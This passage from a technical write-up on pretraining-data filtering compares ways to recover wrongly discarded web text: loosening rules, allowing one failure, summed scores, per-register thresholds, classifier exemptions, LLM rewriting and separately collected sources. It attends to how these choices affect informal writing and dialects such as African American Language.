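The best rule to loosen is the one that alone rejects the most good pages, even if another rule alone rejects more pages overall. In the forum example, 90 threads failed only the length rule and 60 failed only the stop-word rule. If someone read both sets and found 40% of the first and 80% of the second worth keeping, dropping the length rule would recover 36 good threads and 54 bad ones, while dropping the stop-word rule would recover 48 good and 12 bad.

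A narrower change may bring back less junk. If the letter rule ignored punctuation, most software manuals should pass. FineWeb's looser punctuation rule already lets through pages that mix prose with lists.

The tests in *FLUX* suggest how much text a single rule can discard. The table lists the yield and benchmark score of each version of the pipeline, with two existing pipelines for comparison.

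| Filters | Tokens kept (billions) | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Address and language only | 42.4 | 41.8% |
| Plus standard document rules and C4's blocklist | 23.4 | 44.2% |
| Plus line cleaning and further document rules | 21.0 | 44.7% |
| Final version: no blocklist, six more line rules | 27.2 | 45.5% |
| FineWeb's pipeline | 24.5 | 44.3% |
| DCLM's rules, without its classifier | 24.8 | 44.4% |

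The extra 6.2 billion tokens in the final version almost certainly came from dropping the blocklist. The paper credits line-level cleaning for the high yield, but the six added line rules can only delete text. The extra tokens make up 23% of the final corpus, close to the 21% of tokens that the same list removed from C4.

The benchmark score rose by 0.8 points at the same step, though part of that gain may be chance. The pipeline still blocks adult sites by address. The blocklist is the obvious rule to drop first for a builder worried about excluding African American Language (AAL).

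### Repairing lines instead of dropping pages

A pipeline designed to edit pages rather than discard them can still discard many. On a sample from a 2025 crawl, the line rules in *FLUX* deleted 1.4 billion tokens. The 5% limit applied next removed another 3.0 billion by discarding 6.5 million pages, 15% of those that reached it. The discarded pages averaged 460 tokens and the surviving ones 990, probably because a few bad lines make up a larger share of a short page. A builder could instead judge the text that remains after the edits, for example by its length and whether its sentences still connect.

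Instead of deleting a bad line, the builder can mask it, which leaves it in the page but excludes it from the training loss. The model then reads the line as context without learning to produce it. In the washing machine thread, masking a warning typed in capitals would keep the exchange intact. However, masked lines still use training compute.

A language model can make finer edits than fixed rules, but it takes more computation. *RefineX* (2025) describes a model that writes a short editing program for each page, which builders can use alone or after filtering. In *ReScraper* (2026), a small model extracts the main text from the raw page and then chooses one of four operations for it. Either approach can save a page with one bad paragraph, but the result depends on what the model has learned to treat as noise. A model that treats dialect spelling as an error would do more damage than a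 rule that deletes menus.

### Allowing one failure

A builder can also keep every rule but allow each page to fail one of them. If a page passes each of n independent rules with probability p, the chance of keeping it rises from pⁿ to pⁿ + n(1 − p)pⁿ⁻¹. The table gives both probabilities for eight rules.

| Pages | Pass each rule | Survive pass-all | Survive with one failure allowed | Increase |
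|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 95% | 66% | 94% | 1.4 times |
| Group B | 90% | 43% | 81% | 1.9 times |
| Junk | 60% | 1.7% | 10.6% | 6.3 times |

The survival ratio between groups B and A rises from 0.65 to 0.86. But junk pages, which fail the filters most often, benefit most.

Suppose the pool holds 1,000 pages from each group and 4,000 pages of junk, all of the same length. Junk then grows from 6% of the surviving text to 20%. Group B's share of the training set stays at 37%, because the extra junk cancels out its gain. The builder has nearly twice as many distinct pages from group B, but a model trained on a fixed number of tokens will get no more tokens from group B than before. The repair helps only if a later step removes the returned junk or the builder samples group B more heavily.

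The harm from that junk would depend on the size of the training run. Mohri and colleagues added random strings, or extra web pages with their words shuffled, to a sample of Common Crawl. A model with 15 million parameters did worse with either kind of junk, but one with 330 million eventually did better with the shuffled pages, except when they outnumbered the original text eight to one. Spam may be less useful than shuffled pages, which still show which words occur together.

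The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from the company Reflection, gives evidence from a more realistic setting. Reflection sorted English web text into twenty quality tiers and tested how many to keep. Keeping the top three tiers worked best at the smallest scale and the top six at the largest, so larger runs can use looser filters.

In the forum example, allowing one failure raises survival from 55% to 77% for threads and from 78% to 92% for news articles. The ratio of thread survival to news survival rises from 0.71 to 0.84. Real rules overlap, which reduces the benefit for pages that fail several at once.

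The builder also has to decide what counts as one failure. A song with a long chorus may exceed several of Gopher's repetition limits, so the allowance won't keep it unless those limits count as one rule. Filters for language and adult sites should probably still exclude any document that fails them.

### Replacing vetoes with a summed score

A summed score adds a penalty for each rule a page fails and removes the page only if the total exceeds a limit. In the simplest version, each penalty is one and the limit is one, so a page can fail one rule and still be kept. A builder can also make the penalty grow with the distance from the threshold, so that near misses add little to the total.

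That choice affects the two passages tested earlier differently. Equal penalties would keep both. Under scoring by distance, the manual would get a small penalty, because with the tokeniser it fell 14 percentage points short of the letter rule's minimum. The creole passage would get the largest penalty possible, because it contains no listed stop words. Scoring by distance therefore helps writing that falls just short of a standard, but does little for a language that the standard doesn't fit.

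A builder can also require a second signal before a rule removes a page. Beam's second round of filtering on programming pages removed a page with an odd layout only if its quality score was also low.

### Setting thresholds for each register

The Beam report also contains the strongest recent evidence for using different rules on different kinds of text. Its builders sorted web pages into mathematics, code, other science and technology, general English, and other languages, then designed rules for each. They asked a language model to rate a sample of thousands of pages per domain from 0 to 4, and measured each candidate rule by its efficiency:

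efficiency = (mean rating of kept text − mean rating of all text) / share of tokens removed

Removing pages at random has an expected efficiency of zero. A rule that removes 20% of the tokens and raises the mean rating from 1.5 to 1.7 has an efficiency of 1. Before choosing a rule, the builders also read pages that the leading candidates would remove.

The resulting rules removed 15% of the science and technology tokens, 18% of the code tokens and 45% of the mathematics tokens. The builders then tested Gopher's standard thresholds on the technical web text in their final training mix. Those thresholds would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in each domain, about 1.8 trillion in total. Because this text had already passed Beam's own filters, most of those removals would have been mistakes by the builders' standards.

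Informal writing gained nothing from this arrangement. Forum threads, lyrics and most dialect writing presumably stayed in the general English pool, where the rules removed 68% of the tokens and a classifier removed 55% of the rest. The same method could give conversation its own thresholds, but the rating prompt would have to set coherent conversation as the standard. If the standard were educational value, a rule that deleted small talk would appear to work well.

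### Exempting pages that a classifier rates highly

In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) tested a way to keep the rules for most text while exempting the best pages. They started with heuristic rules from C4 and Gopher, plus a perplexity filter, which removes pages that a simple model trained on Wikipedia and books predicts poorly. They then scored text from 13 crawls with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and counted text scoring at least 3 out of 5 as high quality.

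They also switched their text extractor from Trafilatura to jusText. The table separates the effect of this switch from that of the filters. The total in the last row is calculated from the other counts.

| Extractor and filtering | All tokens (billions) | High-quality tokens (billions) | MMLU | Average of eight other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trafilatura, all pages filtered | 994 | 80 | 55.4 | 60.6 |
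| jusText, all pages filtered | 1,380 | 104 | 54.1 | 60.9 |
| jusText, no pages filtered | 1,804 | 127 | 55.5 | 60.3 |
| jusText, high-quality pages exempt | 1,403 | 127 | 57.5 | 60.6 |

With the extractor held constant, the filters removed 18.1% of the high-quality tokens and 24% of the others. By the classifier's standard, this was only slightly better than random deletion, and it raised the high-quality share of the text from 7.0% to only 7.5%.

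Dropping the filters raised the MMLU score from 54.1 to 55.5, and exempting only the high-quality pages from them raised it to 57.5. The average of the other benchmarks barely changed. Each score comes from a single model with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, so differences of a few tenths mean little, but the 3.4-point MMLU gain is harder to dismiss as noise.

The new extractor produced 30% more high-quality text but lowered the MMLU score by 1.3 points. Su and colleagues report a 57% increase in high-quality tokens from the new extractor and the removal of the filters combined. Removing the filters accounts for only the increase from 104 billion to 127 billion tokens, or 22%. The two changes together raised the MMLU score by 2.1 points over the original pipeline.

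The exemption depends on a score for educational value, so it recovers pages that resemble textbooks. This is probably why scores improved on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, but not on the other benchmarks. A casual conversation that fails the rules will usually score low too, and the same classifier kept very little AAL-labelled text in FineWeb-Edu.

An exemption like this can widen the gap between registers. Suppose the rules keep 40% of forum threads and 70% of encyclopedia articles, and the classifier then restores 2% of the rejected threads and half of the rejected articles. Survival rises to 41% for threads and 85% for articles, but the ratio of thread survival to article survival falls from 0.57 to 0.48, so threads make up a smaller share of the combined text.

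### Accepting a page on any score

One classifier's scores are also a poor guide to which pages other classifiers will rate highly. Su and colleagues compared the pages that the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers rated highly in one crawl.

| Rated highly by | Share of pages rated highly by either |
|---|---|
| Both classifiers | 10.1% |
| FineWeb-Edu only | 35.4% |
| DCLM only | 54.4% |

Requiring pages to score highly on both classifiers would discard nine-tenths of those that score highly on at least one. Britannica and an online dictionary were among the most common sources of pages selected by the FineWeb-Edu classifier, while the DCLM classifier's top sources included LiveJournal and a fan fiction archive. Accepting pages that score highly on either would therefore admit some personal and creative writing that FineWeb-Edu's educational score alone would exclude.

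For their final dataset, Su and colleagues ranked each page with three classifiers and kept its highest rank. This method rated 25% of the text as high quality, compared with 9% to 14% for each classifier alone, and the resulting model had a slightly higher benchmark average than models trained using any one of the classifiers.

*FLUX* also accepts a page if either of two classifiers scores it above a threshold, and its final pipeline kept 50 billion tokens from one crawl, compared with 40 billion for DCLM. Keeping more text did not always raise the score. The best pair of thresholds kept 27% of the text and scored 50.7%, while the loosest pair kept 33% and scored 50.1%. One of the classifiers selects pages that resemble benchmark questions, so the pages it recovers and the scores are weak evidence about informal writing.

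Keeping any page that passes at least one classifier gives a builder a simple way to protect a neglected register. A classifier trained on good conversations can then only add pages, whereas it could only remove them in a cascade that requires pages to pass every filter. People would still need to check the added pages, since a classifier that learns to recognise AAL from song lyrics may also accept lists of song titles.

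### Rewriting rejected pages

Builders can also have a language model rewrite poor pages. Su and colleagues used a model with 12 billion parameters to turn 403 billion tokens of low-quality text into 336 billion tokens in the style of Wikipedia. Replacing the originals with the rewrites raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 52.5 to 54.0. The MMLU score fell from 48.2 to 47.1, and the researchers suspect that the rewrites may have introduced some misinformation. They did not check whether the rewrites were accurate or faithful to the originals.

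*Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave the model more freedom. A model with 70 billion parameters identified each page's purpose and wrote an improved version. A classifier then chose the best tenth of the rewrites, and about 82% of those came from pages outside the best tenth of the originals. Mixing these rewrites with the best original pages raised the average score on 22 tests by 1.0, 1.3 and 2.5 points for models with roughly 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The team tested rewrites alone only at the two smaller sizes, where they did worse than the originals.

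Given this freedom, the model often added its own content when a page was short or consisted of product listings. The rewrites also had less varied wording than the best original web text.

In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2025) trained much smaller models to rewrite pages, rewarding them for quality and for keeping the original's meaning, structure and approximate length. In a test with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, their rewrites raised the average score from 28.6 to 29.9, compared with 29.0 for the method of Nguyen and colleagues. Wikipedia-style rewriting lowered the score of a larger model from 35.4 to 34.0.

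Small rewriters also make the repair take less compute. Yu and Xiong report that theirs ran up to 87 times as fast as the 70-billion-parameter one. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that models trained on text from a 1-billion-parameter rewriter did at least as well as models trained on text from a 27-billion-parameter one, although a 270-million-parameter rewriter was too small.

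These three projects rewrote pages that a classifier had scored low, and none tested pages rejected by heuristic rules, such as those for punctuation or stop words. Nguyen and colleagues started from text that had passed RefinedWeb's rules, as did Yu and Xiong, while Su and colleagues kept their filters in place for low-quality text. The gains might carry over to rule-rejected pages, but many of those contain too little text for a faithful rewrite.

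A larger objection is that a rewrite recovers information but not the way someone wrote it. A Wikipedia-style version of the washing machine thread might be "A blocked pump can prevent a washing machine from draining." This keeps useful knowledge but loses the questions, the replies and the mention of the sock. A standard English version of the creole passage would teach a model how to cook rice and peas without teaching it any Jamaican Creole.

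Even a rewriter trained to be faithful can erase a dialect. Yu and Xiong's rewrites preserved about 95% of the originals' key points, but the most common edit was paraphrasing, which includes correcting grammar. In AAL, "He be driving" means that he drives regularly. A rewriter might "correct" it to "He is driving", which loses the dialect and changes the meaning. The rewards for structure and length may help a forum thread keep its shape, but none of the rewards is for keeping a dialect's grammar.

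Builders sometimes remove informal language when they rewrite text to recover it. *From Data to Device* describes rewriting 84 billion tokens of German text as textbooks, children's textbooks or blogs. Models trained only on the rewrites did about as well as models trained on better original text. The rewrites totaled 73 billion tokens, and the paper suggests they were shorter because they left out repetitive, colloquial and non-educational content.

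If a builder counts such rewrites as surviving pages, an audit will overstate how much of a group's writing remains. The pass record should list the rewrites separately, and the auditor should check them for dialect features and conversational turns.

### Adding separately collected text

Changing the filters cannot recover writing that the crawler never collected or speech that nobody wrote down. A builder needs another source for these, such as interview transcripts, community newspapers or a forum that agrees to share its archive. This is often the most expensive fix per token, because someone has to find the text, obtain the rights and check it. It is also the only way to add a spoken dialect that rarely appears online.

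New sources should not go through the web rules that caused the problem. Interview transcripts don't need a test for keyword spam, and a 50-word minimum would remove most individual turns in a conversation. Builders already include outside sources. In most of the training runs in *Nemotron-CC*, 3% of the mix was conversational text from outside the crawl.

Repeating a small collection helps only up to a point. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work that found diminishing returns after a model had trained on the same text four times. At four passes, a collection of 10 million tokens supplies 40 million, or 0.004% of a trillion-token run. A developer who wants a dialect to make up 0.1% of that run would need 250 million distinct tokens.

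Collecting text directly also lets the builder ask speakers for permission and record how they describe their own language. Those descriptions give later audits more reliable labels than a classifier's predictions.
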